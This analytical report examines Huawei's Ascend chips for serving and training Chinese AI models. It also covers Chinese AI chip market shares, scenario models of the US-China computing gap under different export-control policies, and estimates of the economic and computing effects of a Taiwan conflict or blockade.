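The image model eventually scored 48.0% on one of its tests, at least as good as the reference result, so the chips were computing correctly. Yu did not run a controlled speed comparison with NVIDIA chips, and the 910 is from an older generation than the chips DeepSeek now uses.

Large developers get more help. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that only CUDA and CANN had software ready that worked well when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. A year earlier, only CUDA was ready for DeepSeek's new models. TrendForce reports that Cambricon and Hygon chips also supported V4 at launch, so the paper may leave out some Chinese software.

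At first, V4 produced one or two tokens (word fragments) a second for each user on AMD's MI355X chip, which is slower than people read. Within a month, AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster on the same chip by writing better software.

DeepSeek also writes some of the software that Huawei lacks. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of its tools for multiplying matrices and moving data between chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, see this as a trade, because Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

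### Training on Chinese chips

Developers first pre-train a model on trillions of tokens of text. They then post-train it, for example by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. In pre-training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Much of post-training resembles serving a model to users, because many copies of the model generate answers independently. A claim that a company "trained" a model on Ascend may therefore refer only to post-training, which is easier.

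| Model | Chips used for pre-training | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 2,048 NVIDIA H800s | DeepSeek's technical report |
| DeepSeek R2 (2025) | Ascend, but the attempt failed | Press reports |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | Not disclosed, probably NVIDIA | Outside analysts |
| DeepSeek V5 (planned) | Ascend 950, in 2027 | Press reports |
| Huawei Pangu Ultra (2025) | About 6,000 Ascends | Huawei |
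| Zhipu GLM-Image (2026) | Ascend | Zhipu and Huawei |
| Meituan LongCat 2.0 (2026) | More than 50,000 Chinese chips of an unnamed type | Meituan |

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to NVIDIA chips.

Huawei announced that its Ascend chips would support DeepSeek's V4 model, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that neither said which stage of training. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 doesn't name the chips used for pre-training either, according to *DeepSeek V4*, from the newsletter zerofuturetech. In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming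 model on Blackwell chips, which US law bars from China.

Huawei has since helped to show that Ascend can handle V4's post-training. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that a team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to adjust all of the model's parameters. The claim comes from the city government of Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, but a technical paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), appears to describe the same work.

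Training V5 would be a much harder test of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as its main training chip in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese financial newspaper. DeepSeek could still change its plans, as it did with R2.

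Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence so far that Chinese chips can pre-train a very large model. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Cunningham estimates the total for 35 trillion tokens as

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their theoretical speed, as Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra, and allows for interruptions. The run would then have taken about 1.7 million chip-days, or 34 days on 50,000 chips. That is feasible, but Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed. The finished model performs far below the leading ones.

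Meituan disclosed that its chips had less memory than NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950, and Cunningham thinks the 64-gigabyte Ascend 910B is most likely. If so, part of China's largest known domestic training run may have relied on dies made in Taiwan, because TSMC made many of the 910B's dies.

Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so it has more reason than most to avoid NVIDIA. In January 2026 it said it had trained GLM-Image, its image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. A month later it said that GLM-5, its much larger language model, could run on chips from seven Chinese makers, but this doesn't show that it trained GLM-5 on any of them.

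Alibaba and Baidu also use chips of their own design. The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba was training smaller models on its chips and that Baidu was trying out its Kunlun P800 chip for new versions of its Ernie model. Both still used NVIDIA chips for their most advanced work.

Developers gain from appearing to use Chinese chips, because it pleases officials who want them to stop buying from NVIDIA and can move share prices. Investors bought shares in Huawei's suppliers on 2 December 2026 after DeepSeek published more Ascend software (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Developers with smuggled NVIDIA chips have a reason not to mention them, since doing so could expose their suppliers to prosecution. Some technical reports don't name the chips used. Ant Group's 2025 report on its Ling models, for example, identified them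 only as devices A to E.

### Serving on Ascend

The evidence for serving is better, because DeepSeek has published its code and some measurements. It has served part of its paid traffic on Huawei chips since V4's release. In a two-hour sample from its Ascend 950 systems, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and the rest arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

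These speeds are good enough for a leading commercial service, but the test conditions made them easier to reach. DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input, so the chips didn't have to process it again. The model, V4.1 Flash, was also from the smaller of DeepSeek's two lines. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. NVIDIA reports more than 150 tokens a second per user for V4-Pro on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Neither result shows how many users each chip can serve at once, which largely determines the cost.

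Cunningham used a model of both systems to estimate how many Ascends it takes to replace one of NVIDIA's GB300s:

| Measure | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Serving (950DT) | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Peak arithmetic speed (950DT) | About 5 |
| Training (910C or 950DT) | 8 to 10 |

Matching NVIDIA takes fewer Huawei chips in serving than in training because serving depends more on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is closer to NVIDIA. In training, arithmetic speed matters more, and Huawei's systems lose more time to communication and failures. Cunningham also estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as NVIDIA's GB300.

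DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 4,000 Blackwells. That four-to-one ratio is reasonable for serving models, but Cunningham estimates that the same chips would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s for training.

That fleet could handle most of DeepSeek's business. Cunningham thinks it could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it mostly ran Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if it ran only Pro. DeepSeek's paying customers need roughly 3 to 10 trillion a day. DeepSeek has not abandoned NVIDIA, though, and its new serving software also supports Blackwell chips.

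### Many weak chips against a few strong ones

Huawei joins many chips with fast links so that it can spread a large model over them and keep most of the communication inside one system. Each of the 72 chips in NVIDIA's standard Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 gigabytes a second to chips in other racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks at 400 gigabytes a second per chip, so the chips in a 200-chip job may exchange data faster on Huawei's system.

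The larger system uses much more power. Cunningham puts 42 CloudMatrix systems at about 23 megawatts, or roughly 550 kilowatts each. A Blackwell rack needs about 145 kilowatts if each chip accounts for 2. At 16-bit precision, CloudMatrix is rated at 300 quadrillion operations a second and the Blackwell rack at about 180 quadrillion:

550 ÷ 145 ≈ 3.8 times the power

300 ÷ 180 ≈ 1.7 times the speed

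Huawei's system therefore uses more than twice as much power for the same amount of arithmetic. China has plenty of electricity, so this is less of a handicap there than in many other countries.

Huawei's newer systems are larger still. The speeds for the 950 systems and NVIDIA's racks come from multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed:

| System | Chips | 4-bit operations (quintillion a second) |
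|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, size given by Xinhua | 1,024 | 2 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, full plan | 8,192 | 16 |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 4,096 | 16 |
| NVIDIA rack, Blackwell B300 | 72 | 1 |
| NVIDIA rack, Rubin | 72 | 2.5 |

Huawei announced the Atlas 950 as an 8,192-chip system, but in September 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported a maximum of 1,024 chips for that generation. Epoch AI describes the full system as eight groups of 1,024 chips, with each group made up of 16 racks of 64. The two figures would be consistent if Huawei has so far delivered only individual groups. One group has less computing power than a single 72-chip Rubin rack.

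The full system would be faster in theory, but distant chips would have to share links. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but Huawei doesn't publish how much data can cross the whole system at once. Programmers would have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. That is possible for models like DeepSeek's, which consist of many "experts", small sub-networks that can sit on different chips and exchange short messages.

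More links also mean more parts that can fail. Huawei addressed this in September with the Atlas 960E, which converts electrical signals to light a few centimetres from the processor. According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 of its new optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs without a fault. The power saving is about 134 watts per chip. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) puts the number of modules replaced at 40,000. Huawei also says it can link up to a million chips in one cluster, which would take two thirds of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

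### Shares of the Chinese market

NVIDIA was still the largest supplier in 2025 by number of cards, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Reuters reported in 2026:

| Supplier | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| Alibaba | 265,000 | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |
| Baidu | 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |

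Estimates for the smaller companies vary, and Cunningham puts Cambricon at 142,000. NVIDIA's 2.2 million probably includes many cheaper cards. NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion of H20s in 2025 before the April restriction, or about 380,000 chips at an assumed $12,000 each. Most of the total must therefore be other products, such as graphics cards below the American thresholds. The count also gives a graphics card the same weight as an Ascend 910C.

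NVIDIA's share has probably fallen sharply since. The brokerage Bernstein forecast in late 2025 that it would drop to about 8%. But Chinese internet companies have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, and if NVIDIA delivers them, it could again ship more cards in China than Huawei.

The November 2026 rule on renting foreign computing power is pushing developers toward Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites a brokerage report that leading developers intend to adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, though the report calls training a major challenge.

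### Ascend outside China

Huawei needs foreign customers to make Ascend a worldwide alternative to NVIDIA, but it has sold few systems abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the announcement a day later. Bloomberg reported that July that Huawei had offered small numbers of older chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal.

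Huawei is now trying to rent out computing power instead. It planned to open its Ascend 950 cloud service in China on 30 September 2026 and in other countries on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). TechNode reported on 1 December that the service had launched overseas. Foreign customers can use it without buying or importing a chip, though American officials have warned that using Ascend chips anywhere may carry legal risks.

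The November rule may help Huawei find customers, because many companies in South-East Asia now need an American licence for NVIDIA's best chips but not for Huawei's. Huawei's main difficulty is supply, which is short even in China. The 3,000 Huawei chips once announced for Malaysia would have had the computing power of at most 2,400 H100s, while ByteDance alone reportedly planned to use Blackwell chips there equivalent to more than 80,000 H100s.

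## Scenario models of the computing gap and of losing Taiwan

Strict American enforcement of export controls could leave the United States with 17 times as much AI computing power as China in 2030, or only five times as much if China learns to make more chips. Both figures come from scenarios that Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026, which compare two American policies. Other researchers have modelled a war or blockade that stops Taiwan's factories, mainly to estimate the cost to the world economy.

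### Two policies and two rates of Chinese growth

In Rhodium's first scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The last column below shows Rhodium's ratios as shares, with the American total set at 100 in each year.

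| Policy | Year | Chinese chip production | American lead | China, if the US has 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 2027 | | 7-fold | 14 |
| Bargaining | 2030 | Slow growth | 5-fold | 20 |
| Bargaining | 2030 | Fast growth | 3-fold | 33 |
| Enforcement | 2027 | | 12-fold | 8 |
| Enforcement | 2030 | Slow growth | 17-fold | 6 |
| Enforcement | 2030 | Fast growth | 5-fold | 20 |

These ratios compare all the computing power running in the United States with all the computing power Chinese companies can use. They are much smaller than the ratios for yearly output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, a gap of more than 25 to 1. Feith, a former White House official now at the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that implies a gap of between 43 and 111 to 1. The gap in installed computing power is smaller because China's total includes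 NVIDIA chips that Chinese companies bought in earlier years, smuggled in or rent abroad.

Other estimates of the current gap are close to Rhodium's starting point of about 6 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at 9 to 1, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% of the world's AI computing power and other countries 10%, which leaves 75% for the United States, or 5 to 1 over China. The estimates may differ partly because chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia could count as Chinese, Malaysian or American.

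Chinese production matters little in 2027 but a great deal by 2030, because old chips soon become a small part of the total. If installed computing power doubles every year (an illustrative rate), chips in place at the end of 2027, including the NVIDIA hardware China already has, make up only an eighth of the total at the end of 2030. Under strict enforcement, China could not replace that hardware with newer American chips, so nearly all of its growth would have to come from SMIC, CXMT and their domestic competitors.

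In the table, policy and production change China's share by about the same amount if the American total in 2030 is the same in every case. Faster Chinese production adds 13 or 14 points, and strict enforcement removes as many. Faster production more than triples China's computing power under enforcement, when the share starts at 6 points, but increases it by only two thirds under bargaining. These differences are approximate because Rhodium rounds its ratios.

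Rhodium's fast-growth case looks optimistic beside Epoch AI's projections, which imply that NVIDIA will make chips equivalent to about 100 million H100s in 2028. Suppose NVIDIA's output then stops growing, and two thirds of it goes to American data centres:

3 years × 100 million × 2/3 = 200 million H100-equivalents

With a five-fold US lead, China would make 40 million H100-equivalents from 2028 to 2030. In Epoch AI's case of very fast growth in Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million in 2030. If its output doubles each year until then, it makes 21 million to 32 million over the three years, and other Chinese designers might add a quarter to that. Only the top of the range comes close to 40 million, even if NVIDIA's output stays flat and Google's and Amazon's chips are left out. The slow-growth case needs about 12 million over the three years, which is much easier to reach.

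### How much time the controls buy

Supporters of tighter controls argue that these controls gain time. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, describes two scenarios for 2028. Democracies have a commanding lead in AI if Washington tightens controls, and China is close to the frontier if it does not. The favourable scenario also assumes that the United States stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models and that democracies adopt AI faster, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chip controls.

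Rhodium's ratios can be roughly converted into time. If American computing power doubles every year, a 7-fold lead means that China has what the United States had 2.8 years earlier, and a 12-fold lead means 3.6 years. Enforcement would add about nine months to the American lead in 2027. In 2030 it would add about 21 months if Chinese production grows slowly, and still about nine if it grows fast. If American computing power grew faster, the same ratios would represent less time.

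A large lead in computing power does not guarantee an equally large lead in models. Dan Wang puts American laboratories only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, although the United States has several times as much computing power. One explanation, given in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that export controls affect a single training run less than a whole industry. A Chinese developer can gather enough chips for one good model but not enough to run many experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users.

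Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more of it can run more AI researchers and AI workers. He also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs apart. If the United States had nine times China's computing power, split equally among four companies, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. Pooling would require Beijing to take chips from companies that now compete, so the national ratio is probably still the better guide for the next year or two.

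Nine months would be worth much more if AI soon builds its own successors, a question that Rhodium's model cannot settle.

### Whether they speed up Chinese self-reliance

Opponents of strict controls reply that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, while sales of American chips would limit Huawei's market. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, acknowledges that limited sales could in theory hold back Chinese competitors, but argues that Beijing may be restricting imports to bargain for better chips.

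Rhodium's 2030 figures provide a test of this argument. In the case most favourable to it, bargaining keeps Chinese production growing slowly and enforcement makes it grow fast, and the American lead is 5-fold under either policy. So even if controls caused the entire difference in growth, enforcement would leave the United States no worse off in relative computing power in 2030, and would have given it a larger lead in 2027. In every less extreme case, enforcement leaves China with less computing power.

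But the calculation stops in 2030, and a Chinese supply chain would keep growing after that. It also omits what a self-sufficient Huawei might sell abroad. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that sales in a protected home market let Chinese companies cut costs and pay for research, and argues that the United States can match that scale only with its allies. If such an advantage took ten years to develop, a comparison of 2030 totals would miss most of it.

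It is less clear that American controls protect Huawei's market, because Chinese officials kept most licensed H200s out in 2026. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that China already has the motive to catch up, and that American sales only give it the means. Huawei also has more orders than it can fill, so an additional customer raises its prices and profits, which may pay for new factories later, but does not increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory this year.

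The costs to American companies are better documented. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found significant costs for firms that make the restricted technologies. The Asia Society paper focuses mainly on makers of chipmaking equipment, one of the few parts of the industry in which American companies still manufacture much of what they sell. Equipment controls also limit SMIC more than anything else does, so a government that protects these companies' sales has to accept faster Chinese production. Selling finished chips such as the H200 involves a different tradeoff, because they give the buyer computing power but not the ability to make more chips.

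How much computing power the H200 would give China is also disputed. In another paper, the Institute for Progress estimates that clusters of Blackwell chips have only a 1.5-fold advantage over the H200's generation in training, so Chinese laboratories could match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) concludes that Washington should worry less about keeping China a generation behind and more about keeping America's total computing power ahead. Rhodium's ratios compare total computing power, and a million H200s would add the same amount to China's total whether or not a newer chip exists.

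### What China would have without controls

A fair test of the controls compares China today with a China that had never faced them. Few researchers have tried to estimate this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. With the same budgets, they could then have bought 1.6 times as much. The group also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together the two figures imply a gap in purchases of

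4 × 1.6 = 6.4 to 1

of which the controls explain the 1.6. On this estimate, the United States would have been four times ahead even without them, because its companies spend more.

Budgets might not have stayed the same, however. Chinese companies could not buy all the NVIDIA chips they wanted, so their actual spending may understate what they would have spent. In late 2023 Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's finance chief, told investors that China and other restricted countries had been bringing in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China alone had received 20% of NVIDIA's expected output in 2026, it would have had

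0.20 × 23 million = 4.6 million H100-equivalents

That is about five times what Huawei will make in 2026. It is nearly three times the combined supply from all Chinese designers and the smuggling visible in trade statistics, though chips rented abroad would narrow the difference. NVIDIA could not have supplied these chips without taking some from American customers, because TSMC limits how many NVIDIA can make.

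Both calculations leave out Huawei's position. In 2019 Huawei was probably TSMC's second-largest customer, providing about 14% of its revenue. Without the controls, Huawei might now be selling Ascend chips made on TSMC's 3 nm process with Korean memory, in China and elsewhere. China would have better chips and more of them, but SMIC would have fewer orders for advanced chips and CXMT would have less reason to make HBM. The controls therefore seem to have reduced both China's computing power and its dependence on Taiwan.

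### The cost of stopping Taiwan's factories

The best-known estimate of the cost of a Taiwan conflict comes from Bloomberg Economics, which modelled a war and a blockade in early 2024. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) reports that a war would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or 10% of its output, and a blockade about $5 trillion. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* explains that Bloomberg combined several models to cover lost chip supply, disrupted shipping, sanctions, tariffs and falling financial markets. Bloomberg calculated that industries using chips as direct inputs produced nearly $6 trillion a year, or 5.6% of the world's value added.

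More recent figures for a war are similar. Dobell (2026), in *What a Taiwan war would mean*, gives $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output. Insurance Journal (2026) published estimates by country for the first year:

| Economy | Fall in GDP |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

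Estimates for a blockade vary more. The Institute for Economics & Peace, an Australian think tank, puts the first-year loss at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output, and calls that conservative. Vision of Humanity's *Assessing the Global Economic Ramifications of a Chinese Blockade on Taiwan* gives the institute's estimated losses as 7% for China and almost 40% for Taiwan. An earlier study by Rhodium Group assumed a blockade that halts all of Taiwan's trade and found more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Rhodium was not estimating lost GDP, so its figure is not directly comparable with Bloomberg's.

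Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares a Taiwan crisis with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz after the Iran war began. The closure cut off oil, gas and fertilizer, and the International Monetary Fund warned of a possible world recession. When one oil supplier fails, other countries can release reserves or pump more, but no government has a reserve of 3 nm chips.

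All these estimates are uncertain because, as the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* notes, important data on chip supply chains are not public and the indirect effects are hard to model. The estimates also reveal little about AI. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was about $109 billion in the three months to October 2026, an annual rate of $436 billion, or roughly 0.4% of world output. A model could therefore leave out AI chips and barely change its total, unless it included a stock-market crash. Such a model would not show which country would have more computing power afterwards.

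### Earthquakes and power cuts

TSMC has so far lost only days of production to earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, the company had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours, and it estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 was closer to its factories in Tainan and cost about NT$5.3 billion, well under 1% of that quarter's revenue.

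TSMC's main sites stretch along about 300 kilometres of Taiwan's west coast, so one earthquake is unlikely to destroy them all. It could still seriously disrupt the supply of AI chips, because TSMC has concentrated much of its 3 nm production in Tainan. A Council on Foreign Relations article warns that some computing needs depend on a single building. None of the estimates above covers the loss of just one such site.

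Taiwan's electricity supply is vulnerable to a blockade. The island imports nearly all its fuel and generates close to half its electricity from natural gas, but stores only about two weeks' worth of gas. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry rejected this and said the island's chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The government could ration gas, burn more coal and favour chip factories over other users. But TSMC also imports chemicals, wafers and Korean memory by sea or air, and it could not deliver finished chips through a complete blockade.

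### One year without Taiwan

If chip production in Taiwan shut down, stocks of finished AI chips would not last long. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that demand had outstripped supply, and companies do not build up large reserves of chips that customers are waiting for. A wafer also spends months in the factory, so much of the industry's unfinished stock would be trapped on the island. American computing power would stop growing, but the chips already in data centres would keep working.

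Suppose Taiwan's factories stop for one year, starting at the end of 2026. Assume the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents at that point and China has 5 million, which matches Rhodium's starting gap of 6 to 1.

**Dies from Arizona.** TSMC's Phoenix factory can make Blackwell dies now. If it dropped Apple and its other customers, ran 20,000 wafers a month and got 45 good dies from each, it would make

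20,000 × 12 × 45 ÷ 2 = 5.4 million pairs of dies

NVIDIA will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. One American factory could make almost enough dies for NVIDIA, but the dies would be an older generation and Apple would get no chips from Phoenix.

Few of those dies would become working chips, because TSMC still packages them in Taiwan. Assuming Intel and Amkor packaged a tenth of NVIDIA's 2026 volume outside Taiwan in the first year, that would be 590,000 Blackwells, or about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

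Neither Samsung nor Intel could make many additional processor dies within a year, because designers cannot switch foundries that quickly. Both could keep making the AI chips they already have orders for, such as Samsung's version of Tesla's AI5. Samsung's Korean factories would also be near the fighting in a war over Taiwan.

**Chips already on their way.** If one month of NVIDIA's output is in transit or in server factories outside Taiwan, and all of it goes to American customers, that would add 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

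Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese dies and memory. China could also admit the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, each counted as one H100.

At the end of the year, the totals would be

United States: 30 + 1.9 + 1.3 = 33.2 million

China: 5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 6.1 million

The gap would be almost unchanged, at 5.4:1. If China also lost access to the million H100-equivalents it rents abroad, the gap would widen slightly, to 6.5:1. But if American computing power would otherwise have doubled to 60 million H100-equivalents, the United States would end the year with little more than half of that. Its lead over China in new production would fall from more than 25:1 to less than 3:1.

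The packaging assumption matters most. If American companies could package half of NVIDIA's usual volume, they would add 6.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.3 million. The effects of a longer shutdown would be harder to predict. Packaging plants in Arizona could open and package the dies made in Phoenix, while Chinese memory makers could increase their output, so the gap after three years would depend on which country expanded production faster, with both in a severe recession.

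China would not get more computing power by capturing TSMC's factories, at least not soon. Their machines need parts, software and engineers from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that an American threat to destroy the factories is therefore unnecessary as well as counterproductive.

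### The silicon shield

The idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack is called the silicon shield, after a 2001 book by the journalist Craig Addison. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real?* separates the claim that China would not invade, because an invasion would endanger its own chip supply, from the claim that the United States and others might defend Taiwan to secure theirs. Hsu (2022), a former Taiwanese legislator, argued that China's dependence had protected Taiwan because Beijing could not simply seize the factories and use them.

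Critics doubt that chips would influence China's leaders much. The Communist Party wanted to take control of Taiwan decades before TSMC existed. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that if Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack whatever the economic cost. The estimated 11% fall in China's GDP would probably make any Chinese government hesitate, but most of that loss would come from shipping, sanctions and financial markets, and China would suffer much of it even if Taiwan made no chips.

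Asia Times describes a counter-theory in which the factories could encourage China to attack, to secure advanced chips for itself, to deny them to the United States, or both. Seizing the factories for their output makes little sense, for the reasons above, but denying the chips to the United States is a more plausible motive. In the one-year case, China loses little of its own production while growth in American computing power nearly stops. A Chinese leader who believed that AI would soon decide the balance of power might find that attractive, though the United States would still have about five times as much installed computing power as China.

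The second claim, about American help, also has critics. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours fewer American military commitments, published *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024). Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the dependence could become a trap for Washington. Fighting for the factories would be a poor way to keep them running, since a war could destroy them or cut them off even if Taiwan won. The factories may still help deter an attack by making an American president more willing to threaten intervention beforehand.

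Export controls weaken the first claim, at least for AI, because a war cannot cut China off from TSMC chips that it already cannot buy. Lawfare suggests that American controls may be changing the deterrent in this way, and *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) argues that they undermine the older belief that interdependence produces stability. In Rhodium's scenarios, if Chinese production grows slowly, China has 20 units of computing power in 2030 under bargaining and 6 under enforcement. About 70% of its computing power in the bargaining case would then come from chips that TSMC probably made, and a war would stop it from getting more. With fast Chinese production, the share would be about 40%. Under enforcement, which gives the United States its largest lead, the share would be close to zero, so Chinese AI developers would have the least to lose from an attack on Taiwan.

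This effect is limited because AI chips are a small part of what China gets from Taiwan. Chinese customers paid TSMC about $11 billion in 2025, and they can still order chips made on its older processes without the new restrictions. Phones, cars and factory equipment made in China also contain Taiwanese chips that arrive through other suppliers. Controls on AI chips leave most of that trade alone, so they remove one of the losses China would suffer in a war, but larger losses remain.

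China may also be weakening Taiwan's "silicon shield". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad. The article cites this as evidence that China does not want Taiwan for its factories, since it is preparing to do without them. Those preparations would also make losing the factories less damaging to China.

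Nobody can test the shield directly, because China's fear of military failure could equally explain the peace in the strait. Feith told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but that underspending on asymmetric defence, meaning cheap weapons such as mines and drones that increase an invader's losses, would be a concern (Fan (2026), in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Such weapons would deter an attack whether or not Chinese companies still bought their chips from TSMC.
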